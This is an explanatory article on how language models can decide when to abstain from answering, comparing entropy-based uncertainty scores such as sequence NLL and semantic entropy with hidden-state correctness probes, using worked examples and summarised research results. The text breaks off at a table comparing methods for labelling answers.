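# Combining uncertainty scores with correctness probes to decide when a language model should abstain

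## What does it mean for a language model to abstain, and what can it base the decision on?

A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of writing to continue a text one small piece at a time. It nearly always answers a factual question fluently, and the wording gives little sign of whether the answer is true. Researchers call the false answers hallucinations. In question-answering experiments, the word usually has the narrower meaning of an answer that a human or automatic judge marks as incorrect after comparing it with a reference answer.

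A system abstains when it withholds an answer, or passes the question to a person, because the estimated risk of error is too high. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more broadly as a model's refusal to provide an answer. It considers abstention from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. The question may have no answer, the model may be unable to answer correctly, or a reply might do harm. Estimates of error are relevant mainly to the second case.

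On their own, current language models abstain poorly across many kinds of unanswerable question, according to large evaluations cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). Asking a model how sure it is does not solve the problem, because *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that stated confidence is not a reliable signal. So it makes sense to put the decision outside the model, in a rule that someone can inspect and adjust.

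### The rule

In selective prediction, the model produces an answer to a question x, and a separate calculation produces a risk score r(x), which is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The operator picks a threshold, τ (tau). The model answers if r(x) is at most τ and otherwise abstains. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) state this rule in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*.

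Suppose a tourist asks a travel assistant what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The model answers "1932". The risk score is 0.08, below the threshold of 0.20, so the assistant shows the answer. The tourist then asks who led the bridge's painting crew in 1950. The model produces a name just as readily, but the risk score is 0.60, so the assistant replies that it cannot say.

Suppose a hospital doctor asks for the highest safe daily dose of an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys. The model gives a figure, with a risk score of 0.15. Under the travel assistant's threshold, the doctor would see it. A hospital would probably want a stricter threshold, say 0.05, which would send the question to a pharmacist instead. The model, the answer and the score are the same in both cases, and only the threshold τ differs. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective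 Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) lists medical question answering, educational assessment and legal research among the uses where confident errors do the most harm.

The score need not be a probability. A value of 0.15 may mean a 15% chance of error, or it may be on some other scale. Abstaining above a threshold works as long as riskier answers tend to get higher scores. This rule also leaves the model unchanged, so the same model can serve the tourist and the doctor with different thresholds. Abstention training, in which the model learns to say "I don't know", doesn't allow this adjustment because it fixes the share of questions answered once training ends.

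### Coverage, selective risk and AUROC

Two numbers describe how such a system behaves at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers. Selective risk is the share of errors among the questions it answers. Take ten made-up questions, in order of risk score:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
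| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

With τ at 0.40, the system answers the first six questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 6/10, or 60%, and selective risk is 1/6, or about 17%. Without a threshold, it would answer all ten and get four wrong, a risk of 40%. With τ at 0.15, it answers three questions and makes no errors. A system that never answers has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because the denominator is zero.

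A model's coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its accuracy on those questions don't mean much separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Counted over all questions, the first has far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second has far more right ones (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model abstains more skilfully, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its safest 5%. A fair comparison would use their error rates at the same coverage.

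A better score can raise coverage and lower the error rate at the same time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of filtering answers from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the TriviaQA benchmark of trivia questions. The baseline filter asked the model whether its own answer was true and converted the reply into a probability. Replacing it with a selector trained separately on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong, raised mean coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. These error rates may include correct answers in unexpected wording, because grading required an exact match with a list of accepted answers.

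Selective risk also does not measure what happens to the questions the system declines. If they go to a pharmacist, the pharmacist will sometimes be wrong too, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* points out that the output of the whole system is what counts in that case.

The third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), evaluates the risk score without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as one half. The ten questions have four wrong answers and six right ones, which makes 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 20 of those pairs, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUROC of 1.

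Despite its respectable AUROC of 0.83, this score would serve a cautious user badly. If the user tolerates errors in at most 10% of answers, the system can answer only the first three questions, because its answer to question 4 is wrong and has a low score. If that answer had been right, the system could have answered six. Phillips and colleagues make the general point that a high AUROC does not guarantee reliable behaviour when the permitted error rate is low.

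### Choosing the threshold

One way to choose τ is to set a target error rate first. The operator takes a set of questions with known answers, held back from any training, and finds the largest threshold at which the error rate among the answered questions stays within the target. Phillips and colleagues set their thresholds this way. In the ten-question example, which is far too small for setting a real threshold, a target of 20% gives τ = 0.40 and a target of 10% gives τ = 0.15. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the aim as answering as many questions as possible while keeping selective risk under a cap.

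The other way starts from the value assigned to each outcome. Terven and colleagues score a system so that, at a required confidence of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85, and an abstention earns nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − 0.85. This is positive only when p is above 0.85, which means the risk of error is below 0.15. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, Terven and colleagues found that their selector beat the baseline filter but still scored below a system that never answers.

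The cost-based approach is much older than language models. C. K. Chow derived the best rule in a 1957 paper on machines that recognise characters. Chow restated it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) and worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more patterns. To reject a pattern meant to withhold a decision and send the pattern for rescanning or manual inspection. The rule is to reject whenever the probability of the likeliest class falls below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a reject on a scale on which a correct reading costs 0 and an error costs 1. If calling the pharmacist costs a twentieth as much as a wrong dose, t is 0.05. The 1970 paper also noted that rejecting discards some readings that would have been correct, and that the more the machine rejects, the more correct readings it discards for each error it avoids.

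Chow's solution assumes that the relevant probabilities are fully known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked what a system can achieve when it has to learn from a limited number of examples. They adopted the term "selective classification" for a system that combines a classifier with a selection function, which decides whether to use the classifier's output. They showed that even without noise, and with classifiers as simple as linear ones, there are data distributions on which a learner that must guarantee zero errors has to reject everything.

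### Where a risk score can come from

How well the system works depends mostly on how good the score is. The information used to compute it comes from the model's output and its internal calculations.

On the output side, the decision can use token probabilities. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 0.7 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney". The probabilities of the tokens in its actual answer roughly indicate how confident the model was in that answer.

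A language model computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for each token and passes a new list to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list at one layer and token is a hidden state. A hidden state typically holds a few thousand numbers, which people can't interpret just by looking at them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer is correct, without changing the model.

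Most of the probes discussed below use logistic regression. This method multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum z to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training finds the weights that make the outputs best fit examples with known labels, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Researchers have built two families of score from these materials. Entropy scores measure how spread out or uncertain the model's output is. The simplest is sequence NLL, the mean negative log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Semantic entropy takes more work to compute. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Neither score requires knowing the correct answers. Both rest on the assumption that a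 model is more likely to be wrong when its output is uncertain.

A correctness probe is trained directly on past questions, using the model's hidden state for each one and a label for whether the answer was right. The probe is meant to detect information about correctness that the hidden states may carry but the text does not show. Training it requires someone to supply the labels.

Semantic entropy probes share features with both uncertainty scores and correctness probes. Like a correctness probe, a semantic entropy probe takes hidden states as input, but it learns to predict whether semantic entropy is high, so training it requires sampled answers but no correctness labels.

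| Score | What it reads | Needs answers marked right or wrong | Needs more than the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence NLL | Token probabilities of one answer | No | Yes, token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of several sampled answers | No | No |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden state | No | Yes, activations |
| Correctness probe | Hidden state | Yes | Yes, activations |

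The last column matters to anyone who uses a model through an API, the interface through which a company sells access to a model running on its own machines. An API returns text, which is enough to compute semantic entropy, at least in the version Phillips and colleagues use, which is based on the number of answers in each group. Some APIs also return the token probabilities needed to compute sequence NLL. APIs generally don't return hidden states, so either kind of probe requires a model that one can run oneself or the cooperation of the company that runs it.

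The choice of score strongly affects how many of the withheld answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared scores across three models and three sets of factual questions, holding coverage fixed. On average, 59.47% of the withheld answers were wrong when the score was plain log-probability, compared with 84.64% when it was semantic entropy. About two in five abstentions based on log-probability therefore withheld a correct answer.

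Computing an entropy score requires no labels, but relating it to an error rate does. Someone has to check how often answers with a semantic entropy of 0.4, for example, are wrong. An operator who wants to hold errors to 10% therefore needs a set of labeled questions to set the threshold, whichever score is in use. A correctness probe needs additional labeled questions for its training, so a system that combines the probe with an entropy score needs them too, as well as access to the model's activations.

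## How do entropy scores detect wrong answers, and which do they miss?

A model that has learned a fact usually gives the same answer every time someone asks, while a model that is guessing tends to give different answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models asked for the capital of France. One answers Paris, Paris, Paris, and the other answers Naples, Rome, Berlin. Entropy scores measure how much a model's answers vary, so they work well when its wrong answers differ and badly when it repeats the same wrong answer.

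### Sequence NLL

The cheapest score uses only the probabilities that the model computed while writing its answer. If the answer has L tokens, and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_L, then

sequence NLL = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Suppose the travel assistant's model writes "1932" as a single token with a probability of 0.97. Using natural logarithms, the sequence NLL is −log 0.97, or 0.03. The name it gives for the leader of the painting crew takes three tokens, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, so its sequence NLL, averaged over the tokens, is 0.57. The name gets the higher risk score. Calculating these scores takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces the probabilities.

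Without the division by L, long answers would look risky just for being long. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each add up to 2.1, more than the 1.7 for the three-token name, even though the model was at least as sure of every token. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) use both the sum and the average in their experiments and say the two differ in their sensitivity to length.

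The average has its own weakness, because easy words dilute a doubtful one. If the model writes only a year, with a probability of 0.3, the score is 1.20. If it writes the year with the same probability at the end of a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the score falls to 0.13.

Token probabilities also combine doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability among them, so it can look unsure about the answer when only the wording varies.

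### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with the phrasing problem by measuring how much several answers vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and an extended version appeared in *Nature* in 2024. The calculation has three steps.

First, the system samples K answers to the same question, usually ten, at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and at one it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

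Second, the system groups the answers by meaning. A smaller language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, compares them in pairs. Two answers go in the same cluster only if each entails the other. "It opened in March 1932" entails "It opened in 1932", but not the reverse, so these two answers go in different clusters. The system takes the answers one at a time, adds each to the first cluster it matches, and starts a new cluster if it matches none.

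Third, the system computes the entropy of the cluster shares. If cluster j holds n_j of the K answers, its share is s_j = n_j/K, and

semantic entropy = −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + …)

If the assistant's model is asked ten times about the painting crew, it might give one name seven times, a second name twice and a third name once. The shares are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the corresponding entropy terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers named the same person, the entropy would be 0, because the only share would be 1 and log 1 is 0. Ten different names would give the maximum entropy, log 10, or 2.30 nats.

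The full definition uses the total probability of every possible answer with a given meaning. Nobody can add these up, because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length. The share of samples in each cluster is only an estimate of that total. For example, if the model gives a different answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it in about 60% of cases.

The score describes the question more than the particular answer. Systems commonly show the user a separately generated answer, and the entropy is the same whether that answer matches the cluster of seven or the cluster of one.

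Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as simply answering, since most methods of this type need five to ten extra answers. Comparing the answers takes further computation. If ten samples all differ, there are 45 pairs to compare, each in two directions.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues designed the semantic entropy probe (SEP) to avoid most of this computation. Training the probe requires sampling multiple answers per question, but the trained probe estimates semantic entropy from a single hidden state.

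To build the training set, they had the model answer each question once by greedy decoding and stored its hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the semantic entropy. The questions came from standard benchmarks, but any suitable questions would work.

The next step labels each entropy as high or low. The cut-off is the value that minimises the total squared distance between each entropy and the mean of its group. For six questions with entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.03, 1.28 and 2.30, the cut-off falls between 0.33 and 1.03. A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the hidden state. It outputs the probability that semantic entropy is high, so it still gives a graded score.

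The probes used the hidden state at either the last token of the model's answer or the last token of the question. Using the question's last token would let a system decline a question without generating an answer. At the end of short answers, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 in later layers, depending on the model and dataset. The results before generation were slightly lower.

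Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe tracks the model's uncertainty or some accidental feature of the questions. They gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions along with a passage from which it could easily work out the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. On the biomedical benchmark BioASQ, however, they suspected that the probe was using a shortcut. Answers to yes-or-no questions have few possible meanings and therefore tend to have low entropy, so a probe can score well just by recognising that type of question.

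On tasks outside their training data, the probes detected wrong answers almost as well as sampled semantic entropy did. They are trained to predict entropy rather than errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero and the training label for that question is "low", as it would be if the answer were right.

### Why zero entropy is a blind spot

An incorrect answer to which the entropy score assigns low risk is a confidently wrong answer. Semantic entropy handles the extreme case especially badly, because every question whose samples form one cluster gets exactly the same score. Take 100 made-up questions, of which the model gets 60 right and 40 wrong:

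| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ten samples in one cluster | 48 | 24 |
| Two or more clusters | 12 | 16 |

The 72 questions in the first row all have an entropy of 0. At the strictest threshold that allows any answers, τ = 0, the model answers all 72 and gets 24 wrong. This is a selective risk of 33%, only a little better than the 40% from answering everything. Changing τ can't separate the 24 wrong answers from the 48 right ones, because they all have the same score. A hospital that wanted at most 10% errors would have no usable threshold, since the only stricter setting is to answer nothing.

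Wrong answers with zero entropy also limit AUROC. Each can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as one half. So if a is the share of wrong answers with zero entropy, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − a/2. In this example a is 0.6, so the ceiling is 0.70. Because 12 of the right answers have entropy above zero, the best possible value drops to 0.64.

### Errors that models repeat

How much this matters depends on how many wrong answers have zero or very low entropy. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such answers using questions that the model had consistently answered correctly, over one greedy attempt and five sampled ones. They then put a harmless piece of text in front of each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test, and the text contains deliberate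 spelling mistakes.

Some of the answers now became wrong. Simhi and colleagues used three measures to decide which of these errors counted as certain: the probability of the first answer token, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy near zero.

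These errors overlapped between prompts more than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the errors that semantic entropy rated as certain overlapped by 19% between the two prompts, compared with 7% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seemed to make the problem worse. About a fifth of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the tuned one.

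The 10–40% range may be too high. Simhi and colleagues print six examples of confident errors, and two of them are arguably right. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the 2018 remake, while the reference answer, June Lockhart, played it in the original series. A right answer marked wrong will look like a confident error. Simhi and colleagues filtered out 10–45% of the apparent errors for reasons like these, but some evidently remained. Their prompts were also designed to make errors more likely, so the figures don't give a rate for ordinary use.

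*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the model can answer correctly. It calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and fifteen further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as that answer. It calls all other errors inconsistent. The paper reports separate tests of detectors on each kind of error, using four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science benchmark SciQ. Both kinds were tested with equal numbers of errors and the same number of right answers. The ranges below are AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set.

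| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Correctness probe, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy goes from the best of the three untrained detectors to the worst. This is partly by construction, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for having no variation in meaning, the only thing semantic entropy measures. It can even fall below 0.5, since some right answers vary in meaning and so look riskier than the errors. The other detectors' results are more informative, because they also got worse even though the errors were not selected for having high token probability or for fooling a probe.

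Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern holds, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors as models improve. The study tested Llama and Qwen models from 2024, so it's unclear whether the trend continues in newer ones.

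Two papers from 2026 suggest that newer training methods haven't removed the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that models make more consistent errors when they reason before answering. It also cites a 2026 result by Ding on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines answers that instruction-tuned models gave a probability of at least 0.95. Among these, agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

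Detection also depends on the kind of question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompt instead of resampling and checked which errors persisted. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, most errors were the same whatever the prompt. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, many more errors changed at random, as they would if the models were guessing. A detector that relies on disagreement should therefore catch more of the errors on Med-HALT than on TruthfulQA.

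### How large is the single-cluster pile?

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY report the highest figures. They sampled ten answers per question on most of their seven datasets and found that, of the questions with hallucinated answers, between 39% and 99% had all their samples in one cluster. The lowest figure was for AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and the highest was for summaries of invented financial texts. By the formula above, the AUROC at 99% can be at most about 0.505. The measured AUROC on those summaries was between 0.49 and 0.50 for all four models.

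The middle column of this table shows results for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, using standard semantic entropy. The last column shows a variant that uses finer differences between answers.

| Dataset | Standard semantic entropy (AUROC) | Graded variant (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
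| Long-Text QA (questions on long documents) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AA Omni Finance (finance and law facts) | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| SQuAD (answers found in a given passage) | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Financial Summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Cheque Generation (reading handwritten amounts) | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Standard semantic entropy was close to chance on four of the seven datasets and weak on the others. These results don't establish that it has stopped working on recent models, because tasks such as summarising a text and reading a cheque are very different from the trivia questions on which it does well. The samples are also small, with at most 200 questions per dataset and only 30 for Long-Text QA. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1-mini on AmbigQA runs from 0.54 to 0.72. Pawar and colleagues don't state which model the 39–99% range describes.

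The clustering method is a bigger problem. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They put two answers in the same cluster if their embeddings' similarity reached a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the dataset, and did not test whether the answers entail each other. Two cheque amounts that differ by one digit, or two summaries that differ in one name, can have very similar embeddings, so they may end up in one cluster even though they contradict each other. Some of the pile may therefore consist of questions on which the model's answers did vary but were clustered together.

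Counting only identical outputs gives a much lower figure. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. That figure excludes answers that repeat the same error in different words, so it probably underestimates the share of hallucinations that entropy scores miss. The true share presumably depends on the model, the questions and the clustering, so an operator would have to measure it for their own system.

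Entropy scores can also flag correct answers when a question is ambiguous. In AmbigQA, 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers to a question about how many people sit on the jury in a criminal trial, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four when sampled repeatedly will have high semantic entropy without having made a mistake, and a system that abstains because of that score will withhold a correct answer.

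### Can finer scores recover the signal?

Von Neumann entropy, the graded variant in the table, skips the clustering. It takes the matrix of similarities between all the answers, scales it so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and computes the entropy of those eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.96, they are 0.98 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.10. Clustering with a threshold of 0.90 would have put both answers together and returned 0, so the graded score breaks some of the ties by counting small differences between answers.

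For GPT-5.4 this raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on the cheques. The clustering therefore caused part of the near-chance result, and the answers did contain some information about errors. The same score did worse with two other models. It reached only 0.47 on the summaries and 0.58 on the cheques with GPT-4.1-mini, and with Llama 3.3 70B it fell to 0.31 on the summaries, well below chance.

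Changing the sampling method brings only limited gains. Pawar and colleagues tried corrections for meanings that a small sample misses, and for GPT-5.4 these changed the AUROC by at most 0.025. On HotpotQA, raising the temperature lowered the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster from 89% to 79%. Across datasets, however, it did not reliably improve detection, because it can also add variation unrelated to errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes retraining the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure, which is less convenient than leaving the model unchanged.

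Token probabilities still carry some information about correctness when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Pawar and colleagues computed a token-based uncertainty score for these single-cluster questions alone, and its median was higher for hallucinated answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. However, the scores overlapped heavily. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers scored below the median right answer, compared with about 50% for a useless score. *The Alignment Paradox* reports a similar result for answers with a probability of at least 0.95. The entropy of the model's final distribution over possible tokens had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen-8B, while agreement between samples had values close to 0.5.

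Methods that use hidden states have the best results on self-consistent errors, the ones a model repeats. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a correctness probe trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on these errors, and adding a second model's hidden states raised it further. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also reports that a probing method handled high-certainty errors better than existing methods. However, Tan and colleagues' probes did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones in all eight comparisons, so self-consistent errors are also harder to detect from hidden states.

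## How is a correctness probe trained, and what does it read?

A correctness probe learns from graded answers, so it can give two questions different scores even when the sampled answers to each question all agree.

The idea goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar probe on six open models. It notes that the 2022 experiments used proprietary models and came without code.

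### The recipe

1. Collect questions with known answers. The model should get a fair number of them wrong, because the probe needs examples of both outcomes.
2. Have the model answer each question once, usually by greedy decoding.
3. Compare each answer with the reference, and label it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Store the model's hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer.
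5. Set some questions aside for testing. On the rest, rescale each number in the hidden state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts the label.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for other layers, and keep the layer that does best in cross-validation. In three-fold cross-validation, this means training on two thirds of the remaining questions, scoring the other third, and rotating until every third has had its turn.
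7. Measure the finished probe on the questions set aside in step 5.

For a rescaled hidden state with the numbers h₁ to h_d, the logistic regression from the first section becomes

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The risk score is 1 − P(right). Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 0.5 and −1.0, with weights of 1.2 and −0.8 and a constant b of 0.3. Then z is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.7, P(right) is 0.85 and the risk score is 0.15.

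Real hidden states are much longer, which creates a problem. With 2,048 numbers per hidden state and only 300 training questions, a logistic regression can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Regularisation counters this by penalising large weights. Training looks for the weights and constant that minimise

the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], plus λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

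where y is the label, p is the probe's estimate of P(right), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-validation can choose λ along with the layer. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, instead stop training when the AUROC on a validation set stops improving, which has a similar effect.

The split in step 5 has to keep all material from one question in the same set. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper on the same model overstated its results, partly because examples built from the same source item were in both the training and test sets.

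Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues replace the logistic regression with something simpler. They average the hidden states for the questions that the model answered correctly (μ_right) and for those it answered incorrectly (μ_wrong). The difference between the averages, w = μ_right − μ_wrong, gives a direction. If μ is the midpoint between the averages, then

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

The score is the signed distance of h from the midpoint along that direction. For example, if μ_right is (2, 1) and μ_wrong is (0, 1), then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A hidden state of (1.6, 3) has a score of 0.6, which puts it on the "right" side. The score isn't a probability, and reversing its sign makes it a risk score. The method needs only two averages, but it ignores how widely each number in h varies, whereas logistic regression can give a noisy number less weight.

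Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the layer by three-fold cross-validation on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They tried every second layer in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and every fourth layer in larger ones. The AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the model. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end.

Using more layers doesn't necessarily improve a probe. Srey and colleagues compared probes across five models and seven question sets. A probe on the final layer's hidden state at the last answer token had an average AUROC of 0.819. Averaging the hidden states over all answer tokens and layers gave 0.828, but keeping a separate average for each layer gave only 0.809, even though it retained the most information.

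### Before or after the answer

The choice of token limits what the probe can detect. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. The models in their experiments always chose the most likely next token, so each model could give only one answer to a question, and it made sense to ask whether that answer would be right.

If the system samples its answers instead, the model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The hidden state at the end of the question is the same both times, so a probe that reads it there must give both answers the same score. After the model has written "1932" or "1923" as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, the hidden states differ, and a probe that reads them at that point can score the two answers differently. Whether it gives 1932, the correct answer, the higher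 score depends on what it has learned.

AUROC can hide this limitation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt at a task using only that task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is exactly 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score.

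Most tests of correctness probes use one answer per question. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer then comes from two different questions, so the AUROC measures how well the probe ranks questions. It doesn't show whether the probe could tell right from wrong answers to the same question, even if the probe uses the answer's last token.

There is some evidence that probes work better on hidden states from the answer alone than on an average over the question and answer. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, compared a probe on the generated answer token with one on an average over the question and answer tokens. They tested four models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For Qwen3-8B, the answer token gave an AUROC of 0.829 and the average gave 0.757. The answer token was also better for the other three models, but by less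 than 0.01.

Another option is to have the model check its own answer and train the probe on the activations from that step. When Dakhmouche and colleagues did this on TriviaQA, their probe had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. They did not test the same probe without the self-check, so it is unclear whether the self-check accounts for the good result.

### What matters in training

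Researchers have proposed many probes that are more elaborate, but usually with different data, prompts and labels, so their results are hard to compare. Srey and colleagues varied one of these factors at a time and held the others fixed. They trained probes on 19 kinds of internal signal, including hidden states, output probabilities and attention weights (which control how much each token draws on earlier ones).

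Simple probes were hard to beat when the training and test questions came from the same set. Two larger neural networks improved results from weak signals but helped little with hidden states. Adding output probabilities to internal signals often helped, although three scores based on output probabilities had average AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.58 on their own. Some prompts required answers in a fixed form such as "Answer: yes", and these easily predicted tokens may have diluted the scores.

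A probe can be trained on fairly few labels. For Qwen3-8B, performance became useful at 128 to 256 labeled answers, and additional labels improved the best hidden-state probes modestly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that their difference-of-means probe worked robustly with 160 examples, and that 2,560 examples were as good as 48,540. These counts assume a reasonable mix of correct and incorrect answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, 200 labeled answers give the probe only about ten errors to learn from.

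Label quality can matter more than label quantity. A common automatic method, ROUGE, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Suppose the reference is "1932" and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1932". Only one of the answer's five words matches, so a ROUGE score that balances precision and recall is 0.33, and with a cut-off of 0.5 this correct answer counts as wrong. The alternative is to have a second language model compare the meanings. Srey and colleagues checked both methods against a person's judgement on 100 answers per question set:

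| Question set | ROUGE-L agrees with the person | Judge model agrees with the person |
|---|---|---|
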